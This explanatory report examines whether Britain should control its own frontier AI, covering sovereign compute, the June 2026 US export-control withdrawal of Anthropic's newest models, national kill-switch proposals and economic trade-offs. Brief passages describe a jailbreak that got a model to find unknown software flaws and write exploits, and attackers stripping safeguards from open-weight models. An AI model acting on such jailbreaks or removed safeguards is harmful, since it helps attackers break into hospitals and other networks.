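# Should Britain control its own frontier AI? Sovereign compute, national models and an international kill switch

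## What national control of AI means and how the British debate began

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of them, and Chinese companies build most of the rest. British hospitals, banks, laboratories and ministries use them over the internet. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. Some British politicians and researchers want the country to own the computing power and models it relies on, so that nobody abroad can take them away. Others think the larger danger is the technology itself, and want states to agree on limits and a way to shut it down. The two arguments became part of the same debate in the summer of 2026, after US export controls had briefly cut Britain off from Anthropic's newest models and while Parliament was considering a proposed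 power to switch off dangerous AI.

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to use, direct and govern AI without depending on another state's permission. Ministers and MPs have used the phrase more loosely. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, went through the rival definitions (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The science secretary at the time had equated sovereign capability with whatever Britain needs "to become a global leader in AI". The Commons Library had used a consultancy's definition, which was an organisation's capacity to make informed choices about its digital future. Onwurah pointed out that choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would meet that definition. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on the same committee, suggested a stricter definition of sovereign technology as something "that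 a foreign power could not switch off".

These definitions lead to different spending. If sovereignty means leadership, the money goes to promising British science, in the hope (as Onwurah described the reasoning) that foreign suppliers will hesitate to cut off a country whose work they need. This leverage works only while those suppliers care about losing the work. Wrigley's test requires someone to go through an AI service part by part and ask who could stop it.

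### The layers of an AI service

Suppose a radiologist in an NHS hospital asks an AI tool to describe a scan. The application on the radiologist's screen sends the request to a data centre. There the cloud provider's control plane, the software that allocates, starts and stops its machines, has set aside a server for the job. Chips in the server process the scan using the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the server sends the answer back to the screen. Each of these layers may have a different owner. The chips, servers and data centres are together called compute.

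The supply of AI chips is narrow. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a University of Oxford study of an industry in which a handful of cloud companies build the infrastructure and a single manufacturer supplies nearly all the chips. Whoever controls that supply decides who can expand. If a country were refused new chips, those it had already installed would keep working, but the refusal would do more harm each year as they aged. Onwurah told MPs that the US "foreign direct product rule" lets Washington restrict advanced chips and AI-related software. She added that putting a British company on the US entity list, a register of organisations under trade restrictions, could immediately cut it off from cloud services and AI tools as well.

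The data centre supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network lines. Its host state can send in the police or cut the power, whoever owns the machines, but it cannot make a foreign company's machines do useful work without the control plane. Foreign cloud providers run the control planes for most of the AI hardware in Britain. Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, told parliamentarians in July 2026 that the servers "could become unusable" if those companies or their governments restricted access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Sovereign compute is compute that no foreign company or government can switch off or withhold, so being located in Britain is not enough to make a server sovereign.

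National control also depends on who holds a model's weights, because anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can change the model or withdraw it. A few developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights. Anyone can run such an open-weight model and nobody can recall it. This protects British users if the supplier changes or withdraws the model, but it also means that no government can be sure of stopping every copy. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was referring to this difficulty when he explained why Britain could not deal with AI's risks alone. He said that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island" (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

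The application is the easiest layer for Britain to own, but owning it alone gives the least protection. The owner decides what data the model receives and can switch models if the engineers have designed for it. A hospital tool, for example, still needs updates and data connections, and *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, warns that providers could restrict or modify these without notice.

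Owning one layer therefore does little if somebody else controls the layer below. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on the design of such systems, holds that losing control of any layer limits control of every layer above it, however sound those layers are. A British firm might write the radiologist's application and run it on an open-weight model stored on the hospital's own disks. But if the hospital rents its servers from an American cloud company and the company blocks its account, the tool still stops. The paper treats partial sovereignty as the realistic outcome for most systems, because their supply chains cross so many borders, and recommends finding out which layers fall short.

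Storing the data at home does not fix this either. *Sovereign AI* (2025) distinguishes data localisation, which concerns where data is stored, from data sovereignty, which also covers the technology that stores and processes it. A country can satisfy every localisation rule and still depend on a foreign cloud or model. Onwurah also cited US laws that can compel American companies to hand over data even when they hold it in Britain.

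### Two meanings of "kill switch"

British newspapers and politicians use "kill switch" for two different things. The first is a supplier cut-off, in which a foreign company or government withdraws an AI service from its users. Tinline (2026) uses the phrase this way for defence technology in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*. Relying on the most advanced American equipment reduces Britain's autonomy, but Tinline argues that Britain can develop its own capabilities without giving up the alliance. The second is a safety shutdown, in which somebody stops an AI system because it is dangerous.

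Both meanings appear in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, wanted ministers to have emergency powers to halt a "runaway system" before it could damage national infrastructure. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea and turned to the other meaning, arguing that reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over that infrastructure. The article also cites a survey in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. The survey came from Proton, a Swiss company that competes with American providers. Civo and Proton both have a commercial interest in these concerns, but that does not mean the concerns are unfounded.

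The radiologist's tool shows why the two meanings of control call for different policies. If the US government ordered the model's developer to stop serving foreigners, the hospital would lose the tool. A comparable model on British-controlled machines would keep it running, which is a reason to own AI. But if the model began breaking into other hospitals' networks, a British-owned copy would be one more copy to stop, and the British government would need American cooperation to stop a dangerous copy running in Virginia. That risk is a reason to restrain AI, preferably in agreement with other states.

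A single shutdown can be both kinds of switch, a safety measure for one government and a supplier cut-off for another country. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, NEPIC's guide for businesses, reports that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic turn off its newest models for fear that somebody could weaponise them, and Britain lost access without warning.

In Parliament, control in the safety sense has become tied to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a 2026 bill on the security of essential services such as health, energy and water. Computer Weekly reported in May that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed an amendment allowing the government to turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk". Eleven MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed it. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd,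 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office later opposed such a power, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off".

Sobel also wanted to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He meant his bill as a first step towards international rules, but the government would not support it, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Such rules could go as far as an international shutdown mechanism, which would let several states jointly halt dangerous AI training or operation. The mechanism would depend on verification, the means by which each state checks that the others are complying.

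### The institutions

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. According to Narayan, it has over a hundred technical staff. Its influence rests on its expertise and access to the models. When its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the prime minister on growing risks in November 2026, the government published their letter and asked AI companies to be transparent. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records that the government also offered the companies the institute's help with independent evaluation.

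The Sovereign AI Unit works on the ownership side. The science department set it up in 2025 under James Wise, a venture capitalist, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). ai@cam lists three aims for the unit: to invest in British companies that might become national champions, to create British AI assets, and to make Britain the partner of choice for frontier AI companies. The third aim fits poorly with the other two, because nearly all frontier AI companies are foreign. This is one reason ai@cam asks whether British policy amounts to sovereignty or "managed dependence".

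The science secretary launched the unit's £500 million UK Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 at the self-driving company Wayve. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, called Britain one of the top three countries for AI. The fund offers start-ups between £1 million and £10 million of investment, up to a million hours of processor time on British supercomputers, and fast-track visas. In November it joined a funding round for Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol. The round came to more than £500 million (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026), about the size of the whole fund. A fund this size can take stakes in British companies but cannot pay for a British rival to OpenAI.

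Until July 2026 both bodies belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak had created in February 2023. Andy Burnham broke it up within days of becoming prime minister. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office, the central department that supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI, while a renamed business department took on science and innovation. A new AI Taskforce now leads overall strategy. Computer Weekly reported that the government told the Lords it made the change because advances in AI on this scale need a whole-of-government approach from the centre. The Cabinet Office now speaks for the government on both sides of the policy. It opposed the shutdown power in September and announced the Fractile investment two months later.

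In Parliament, pressure on sovereignty comes mainly from Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Its report *Science diplomacy* (2026), published in July, called for an overarching plan and warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", a phrase highlighted in Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026).

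### Timeline

- November 2023: Sunak's government hosts the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and founds the AI Safety Institute.
- February 2025: Keir Starmer's government renames it the AI Security Institute.
- September 2025: Britain and the United States agree the Technology Prosperity Deal; ai@cam lists accompanying promises of £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google.
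- 16 April 2026: Liz Kendall launches the Sovereign AI Fund.
- May 2026: Sobel's shutdown amendment attracts the support of 11 MPs.
- June 2026: US export controls force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models.
- 7 July 2026: the Commons committee publishes its report on sovereignty.
- 20 July 2026: Burnham succeeds Starmer and makes Narayan the first cabinet-level AI minister, as Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reports.
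- 22 July 2026: the government announces how it will divide up the science department.
- 11 September 2026: the Cabinet Office rejects calls for a shutdown power.
- 24 October 2026: ministers promise another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund and £120 million for AISI, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
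- 2 December 2026: Narayan names the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

### The main positions

The previous Conservative government sorted critical technologies into the categories "own", "collaborate" and "access", according to Times Higher Education. The framework was a guide to investment, so it had no category for technology that a government might want less of, a possibility that the present debate includes.

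Supporters of national ownership want Britain to hold more of its own chips, computing power and models because, as Narayan said in the HM Treasury announcement, the country cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

People who want Britain to secure access to frontier AI think self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* therefore defines sovereignty as the ability to act with agency and choice while depending on others.

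Some people want countries to restrain AI by agreeing on common limits. A former Defence Secretary argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that Britain's sovereignty depends on prohibiting superintelligence. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) sees the G20 presidency as an opportunity to pursue such limits if the United States and China take part.

Others combine these approaches. The Oxford Martin School researchers would put the computing power behind critical national functions under British control and develop advanced models jointly with other middle powers such as France, Canada and Japan, which are technologically advanced but cannot match American or Chinese spending alone. Burnham's government also combines approaches, paying for British chips and companies while asking other countries to agree on guardrails.

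## Working out how exposed Britain is to losing access

People who want Britain to own frontier AI and people who would settle for access to it disagree partly about how likely a foreign supplier is to cut Britain off and how much harm that would do. Until June 2026 they had little evidence except analogies. Then the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models from foreigners, and Britain went nearly three weeks without them.

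### The June cut-off

Anthropic had let only selected organisations use the stronger model, Mythos 5, because it feared what hackers might do with it. Fable 5 was a limited version for everybody else. Associated Press' *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Fable had been on general release for less than a week when the order came. On Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting both models under export controls. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use them. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, this included foreigners living in the United States, even those who worked at Anthropic.

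Another American company reportedly prompted the letter by complaining to senior officials that researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safety guardrails, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The jailbreak let users make the model look for unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic thought it was too narrow to justify recalling a product, and said models already on the market carried the same risk.

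The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis. The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but never one that covered every foreigner. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper, adds that US practice had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

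Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said it was recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Allied governments had been relying on Mythos for cyber security work, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and they lost it too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose automated work stopped mid-task. Customers who bought the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic regardless of who resold its models. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

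On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, to use Mythos again. *The Once and Future Fable 5* reports that more than 100 American institutions regained it that week. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after a review, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable came back with tighter guardrails. Meanwhile, OpenAI's newest models had gone only to a small group of American organisations that the administration had approved, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

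Chi Onwurah told the Commons on 9 July that the ban had proved "there is actually a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026)). She was right that the power exists. An official can withdraw a frontier model from Britain by letter, within hours, without published criteria or an exception for allies.

The episode is much weaker evidence of how the US government would treat Britain. The order did not single out any country, and it followed a security complaint rather than a dispute with Britain. It lasted 19 days, and Americans lost the models too. A British company that could manage with Opus 4.8 lost only the advantage Fable had over it.

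The Americans' loss of access is less reassuring than it seems. They lost it because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that could check nationality could obey the next order by cutting off only foreigners, and its American customers would then have little reason to press for the order to be lifted quickly. The letter of 26 June already restored access selectively.

### How often Britain gets models late

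Withdrawal is rare, but delays are common enough to matter. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 26 of them (7%) reached Britain later than the United States or never came, compared with 11% for the EU. Meta had the highest rates, at about 15% in Britain and 26% in the EU.

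The delays mostly affected models that mattered less. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares models' overall ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top model, although European developers could build on it from the first day.

Of the 68 delays and non-releases in the data, the researchers tentatively attribute 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how the rules applied to AI. Britain can therefore reduce this kind of delay itself by telling companies early what its law requires.

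The 7% figure is a poor estimate of the risk of a cut-off, because it counts models that arrived late and the data end a month before the export controls. GovAI found no late public releases in the first five months of 2026, but developers had begun to offer some specialised models, including Mythos, only to organisations they chose. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

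### What Britain hosts and what it controls

Britain could also lose access to computers on its own soil. The Oxford Martin School researchers who briefed parliamentarians in July estimated that the country hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of around 0.1%, about one fortieth of what it hosts.

The difference comes from the control plane, through which a provider can shut a customer out of a server that still has power. Suppose an American cloud company runs one of two identical server halls outside Manchester, and a British university runs the other with software it manages itself. Both halls add to the 4%, but only the university's could add to the 0.1%.

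The Oxford Martin School's announcement defines control in these general terms and does not explain how the researchers counted. A British-owned data centre managed by an American company might be counted either way. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three meanings of "compute sovereignty": how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies make the chips. Even the university's hall would probably fail the third test, because the dominant chipmaker, Nvidia, is American.

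Both Oxford figures are approximate. If the researchers rounded to the digits shown, the 0.1% share that Britain controls could be between 0.05% and 0.15%, and the 4% share it hosts between 3.5% and 4.5%. Britain would then control between 1/90 and 1/23 of what it hosts. The gap is large at either end of that range, but the ratio is too imprecise for a minister to base a target on. Britain's share of the world total also falls whenever another country builds a data centre, even if nothing has changed in Britain. And 0.1% might be ample for the country's hospitals but far too little to train a frontier model, so somebody has to compare the capacity with the work that depends on it.

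### What the Commons committee asked for

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its report the day after the Oxford briefing. It warned that Britain might be unable to rely even on its allies for access to technology, and cited the American restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence. The committee said the government had called sovereign capability a critical priority without being clear what this meant "or how it might be measured". Onwurah asked ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the key dependencies in supply chains, and use the results to guide investment and procurement.

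Ministers had made little of this analysis public. According to the House of Lords Library, a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the science department had made no central assessment of what the US CLOUD Act meant for British government data. The act lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

Keir Starmer, prime minister when the committee reported, argued that publishing a list of technologies needing investment would be "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors", as Times Higher Education reported. The committee replied that secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China and left British technology companies uninformed. It suggested sharing the information in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee if necessary. That would let MPs check the government's work, but start-ups still wouldn't know what to build.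 A better compromise might be to publish the kinds of technology the government wants and keep the names of vulnerable systems secret.

### Judging exposure one use at a time

The Surrey researchers want the loss of frontier AI entered on national risk registers and written into procurement terms, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). To fill in such an entry, a department could work through four steps:

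1. List the uses of AI whose failure would do serious harm.
2. For each use, find out who controls every layer, from the application down to the chips, and who could order that company to stop.
3. Estimate how long it would take to switch to a fallback, and how well the fallback would work.
4. Estimate what each day costs without any AI, and what each day costs on the fallback.

The last two steps fit into a short formula. Let *D* be the length of the outage in days and *F* the number of days needed to start the fallback. Let *a* be the daily cost with no AI and *b* the daily cost on the fallback. Then:

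loss = *a* × min(*D*, *F*) + *b* × max(*D* − *F*, 0)

If the outage ends before the fallback is ready, the second term is zero and preparing the fallback has achieved nothing. One case is too few to estimate how often such outages will happen. But a department can still work out what it would lose in an outage of 19 days or six months, and decide whether it could bear that loss.

Suppose a hospital's cyber-defence software uses an American frontier model, which runs in a British data centre belonging to an American cloud company. The software sorts alerts, helps to decide which security patches to install first, and looks for weaknesses. The table compares an order like the one in June with an order that also made the cloud company block the hospital's account.

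| Layer | Who controls it | If only the model is withdrawn | If the cloud account is blocked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Security software company | Works only if it can switch models | Stops |
| Model | American developer | Stops | Stops |
| Control plane | American cloud company | Keeps working | Refuses the hospital's requests |
| Data centre | American cloud company, under British law | Keeps working | Has power, but the hospital cannot use it |
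| Chips | American cloud company | Keep working | Idle, or working for other customers |

Buying the same model through a second cloud would not help in either case. Customers who lost Fable lost it on every platform at once. A different model on the same cloud would remain available under the first order but not the second. Only a model on machines that no foreign company controls would remain available under both.

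Some tasks need a better fallback than others. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much defensive work does not need a frontier model. Their examples include sorting logs, writing rules to detect intruders, prioritising patches and reviewing code. An open-weight model could do these jobs, and the hospital could have one ready within hours if somebody had already installed and tested it. Without that preparation, buying the servers alone might take months.

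Companies that monitor networks for others say AI has cut the time it takes to investigate a security incident from hours to minutes. In an invented example, a security team of six people, each working eight hours a day, receives 200 alerts daily. With a frontier model, each alert takes five minutes, and the team needs about 17 of its 48 hours. Without AI, each alert takes an hour, so the team examines 48 and leaves 152. Over a 19-day outage, 2,888 alerts would go unexamined, and any of them might be a real intruder. If a fallback were ready after two days and took ten minutes per alert, the backlog would stop growing at 304 alerts, and the team could clear it in about three and a half days.

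The fallback is much worse, however, at searching for flaws that nobody yet knows about. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws on average.

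A defender needs the same skill to find security holes before an attacker does, so a hospital that fell back on Kimi K3 would miss some that a frontier model would catch. The gap may be smaller in practice than in these tests, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Few hospitals would run such searches themselves. Their software suppliers would, so the exposure lies partly in companies the hospitals do not manage.

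Attackers might not suffer the same outage, because they can keep using open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove, while the hospital waits for its supplier. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, found in March that a full attempt at a simulated company break-in cost about £65 in AI fees, although no public model completed it. But in the AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski examined, attackers got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet, all of which the hospital could fix without a frontier model. The Surrey researchers think that, for a country with limited money, a pound spent on these basics buys more protection today than one spent on training an advanced model.

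The hospital's answer would be too optimistic for the country as a whole. In a real cut-off, other hospitals, banks and ministries would turn to British-controlled machines on the same day, and a fallback that works for one of them could fail if they all used it at once. The government would have to add up their needs at the busiest hour and compare the total with the compute it controls.

### Whether a long cut-off is likely

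Many people think that the United States would not deny Britain access to AI for long. American developers earn a growing amount from foreign customers, and the two countries are close allies. The Tony Blair Institute considers it wrong to treat reliance on partners as a threat. The House of Lords Library quotes Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy as being "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would use a kill switch on digital services in Britain or Europe.

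British policy has relied on mutual dependence. Kanishka Narayan told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that AI sovereignty meant having enough "strategic leverage" to ensure continued access. Britain would get this by holding enough of the critical inputs, buying from several suppliers and eventually building its own technology. Onwurah gave an example in the March debate (Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026)). If Britain led the world in protein folding, Google might hesitate to switch off a service when Britain sided with Denmark over Greenland. But the US government might make that decision instead, as the Commerce Department did in June, when Anthropic gave up its own sales to comply. Leverage over a company therefore helps only if the company can change its government's mind.

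Contracts protect customers even less. A supplier that withdraws a model because the law requires it has usually not broken its contract, and it cannot restore the service even if it wants to. Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, had warned eight months earlier that American export controls, sanctions and cloud terms all allow access to be ended. A hospital can still negotiate for notice, copies of its data and software that works with more than one model. The Surrey researchers recommend seeking promises of access through agreements between governments. The G7 countries discussed a scheme of this kind for "trusted partners", according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

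Being a US ally has helped in the past, but not reliably. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and models. The Trump administration cancelled them that May. In December 2025 it suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain, reportedly in part because of disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety law. Its June 2026 order initially made no exception for allies.

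The United States has used access to technology against people it has quarrelled with. In 2025 Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The case shows that American sanctions can reach individual accounts at an institution in an allied country, but cutting off Britain would harm the United States far more than cutting off one official.

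A complete and lasting cut-off therefore looks unlikely without a breakdown in relations that would cause Britain many other problems. Short interruptions and access with conditions attached are easier to imagine. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States, and Britain might face a similar request about its taxes or its online safety law. The threat of a cut-off could be enough to get a concession, but a government with a working fallback could refuse more easily. The fallback would also help if an American developer ran out of money, a risk that Woodward and Rogoyski take seriously because these companies have borrowed and raised much more than they earn.

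### The lesson of GPS

Restricting access also has a downside for the United States. Until 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Other powers did not want to depend on it, and between them they spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives: Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that unexplained limits on AI will drive allies to duplicate it too, since no assurance from Washington is ever fully credible. They think the assurances are even harder to believe because the AI comes from private companies, which have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. They also cite the French president's public warning, after the June order, that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that another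 country might turn off overnight. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* calls such doubts about American reliability justified.

Britain could use the comparison to argue its case in Washington, but it makes duplication sound easier than it would be. Satellite navigation does much the same job from one decade to the next, so Europe could start late and still build a system that worked as well. Leading AI models keep improving, so a country that copied today's best one would soon fall behind. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has also grown about three and a half times a year since 2020. The nearest thing to an AI Galileo would be the consortium of middle powers that the Oxford researchers propose, and it would have to go on paying for new models to keep up.

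## Deciding how much capability Britain should own

A hospital's fallback needs some British-controlled machines and a model that can run on them. Britain could provide these without trying to build an AI industry, and ministers have to decide how much further to go. They can aim to own the whole chain from chips to applications, own a few parts that other countries need, or secure access to foreign AI while owning little.

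### The three aims

The argument for owning the whole chain is that each layer depends on those below it, so a country that owns most of them still needs somebody's permission. Cosine, a British start-up, comes closest to making this case. It announced in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) that it was building a model with "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure". In September it coordinated an open letter asking Andy Burnham for more than £20 billion over five years, about 40 times the original Sovereign AI Fund. The money would go on computing power, data centres, energy and government procurement, according to *Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026).

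Cosine would presumably compete for some of this money, and the government's sovereign AI programme already supports it. Senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech and Leonardo signed the letter, and all three companies had joined the coalition that is helping to design Cosine's model. Telefónica Tech has a Spanish parent and Leonardo an Italian one. Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that uses Nvidia chips. Britain lacks the factories to make its own, as ai@cam notes, so in practice the first aim means owning every layer except the chips.

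Liz Kendall (2026), then the science secretary, argued for the second aim in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI on 28 April. She said a country that wants "true leverage" has to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture". She wanted Britain to keep using the best foreign technology and welcoming foreign investment, while backing its own companies where it had real strengths and investing jointly with other middle powers. In a press release, which Caithness Business reprinted as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), the government promised to focus on a few things "so crucial that we can never be cut out".

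Kendall's examples were AISI, a group of young chip companies, and Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone. She also rejected calls to pause AI, which she called "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She had launched the Sovereign AI Fund twelve days earlier and used the speech partly to promote it.

By July Kendall's list had grown. According to Beyond the Vote, she told the Commons committee that she would like sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute. At an ai@cam workshop a year earlier, participants had judged Britain strong in chip design but weak in compute and in developing large models. Kendall may still have been right to want all three, but for different reasons. Britain needs control of compute and models to protect itself where it is weak, and only its strength in chip design is useful for bargaining.

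The Tony Blair Institute makes the best-known case for the third aim, access. The United States and China together control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and training a leading model costs billions of dollars. The institute therefore thinks that most countries will gain more from using AI widely than from building it, and that failing to use the best systems is among the greatest threats to sovereignty. In an earlier paper, it said Britain should lead in deploying AI and leave training frontier models to the US, China and the Gulf states, according to MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training* (2025).

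The institute wants governments to choose between "control", "steer" and "depend" separately for each layer. In the hospital example, the NHS might control the patient records and enough machines to keep urgent services running. It could steer the application by refusing to buy software that works with only one model. And it could depend on an American developer for the model, provided it could switch to another supplier. Dependence is better when the customer negotiates a share in the development than when it takes what the supplier offers.

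The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, an American company that sells cloud services to governments. A policy of buying access suits Oracle. The institute also published its paper five months before the June export controls, and "predictable access" has been harder to promise since. But its position is closer to Kendall's than the slogans suggest. Keegan McBride, the institute's director of science and technology, welcomed her speech and said Britain must build technologies "that others depend on", according to Martin (2026), in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*.

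ai@cam's objection is that Britain could spend money on ownership and still end up with access. The government pays for research, supercomputers and start-ups. Hospitals and ministries then buy AI from established foreign companies, because those are the easiest to buy from. The start-ups cannot find a large first customer at home, so they close, move or sell themselves to a foreign buyer, and the public has paid to develop somebody else's product. This is what ai@cam means by managed dependence. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia don't prevent it, since they are not binding and mostly offer access rather than a transfer of skills.

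ai@cam's main remedy is for the government to become an "anchor customer", a large and reliable early buyer whose contracts help a company raise money and improve its product. ai@cam argues that AI skills cannot be "banked" for later, because models and the people who build them improve only when the models are used. As a university body, ai@cam stands to gain from public research funding, although this recommendation would send most of the money to companies.

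Other groups have asked for much the same thing. In ARTICLE 19's *Letter to PM Burnham* (2026), campaigners urged him to build British and open alternatives into public contracts as standard. In October, UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). But its chief executive, Tim Flagg, had earlier said that Britain does not need to build everything itself (City AM, *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*). He wanted British companies to have a fair chance of public contracts, which would cost much less than £20 billion. UKAI also cited a Google Cloud outage that disrupted banks and courts. The outage is a good argument for having a second supplier, but British data centres also fail.

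### The economic case

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for $400 million, is the standard example of what Britain loses by selling its AI companies. Dan Howl of BCS, the computing institute, told Martin that the British market is too small for such companies to grow in and that the industry has a culture of selling. City AM's opinion article *If Reeves wants Britain to lead in AI* says that American buyers move a start-up's intellectual property abroad as soon as they own it, and predicts that the American owners of such property will collect most of AI's taxable profits.

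Google's purchase moved control of DeepMind and its profits to California, but the headquarters and many of the researchers stayed in London, where the researchers pay British income tax. DeepMind also lost money for years, and Google covered the losses. Nobody can say whether an independent DeepMind would have raised that much money in London, so the $400 million sale price is very weak evidence of what Britain would have gained by keeping the company.

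To separate the benefits, suppose British customers spend £1 billion a year on an AI service. The supplier pays £500 million for foreign chips and cloud services and £300 million to its staff, leaving £200 million in profit.

- If the supplier is British, the Treasury collects £50 million in corporation tax, at 25%, as well as income tax from the staff. The shareholders get the other £150 million, and some of them may be foreign.
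- If the supplier is American but employs the same staff in London, Britain keeps the jobs and the income tax. It may lose most of the £200 million.
- If the staff are in California as well, Britain loses nearly all of it, though it still has the use of the service.

Half the money goes abroad in every case, because the chips and cloud services are foreign.

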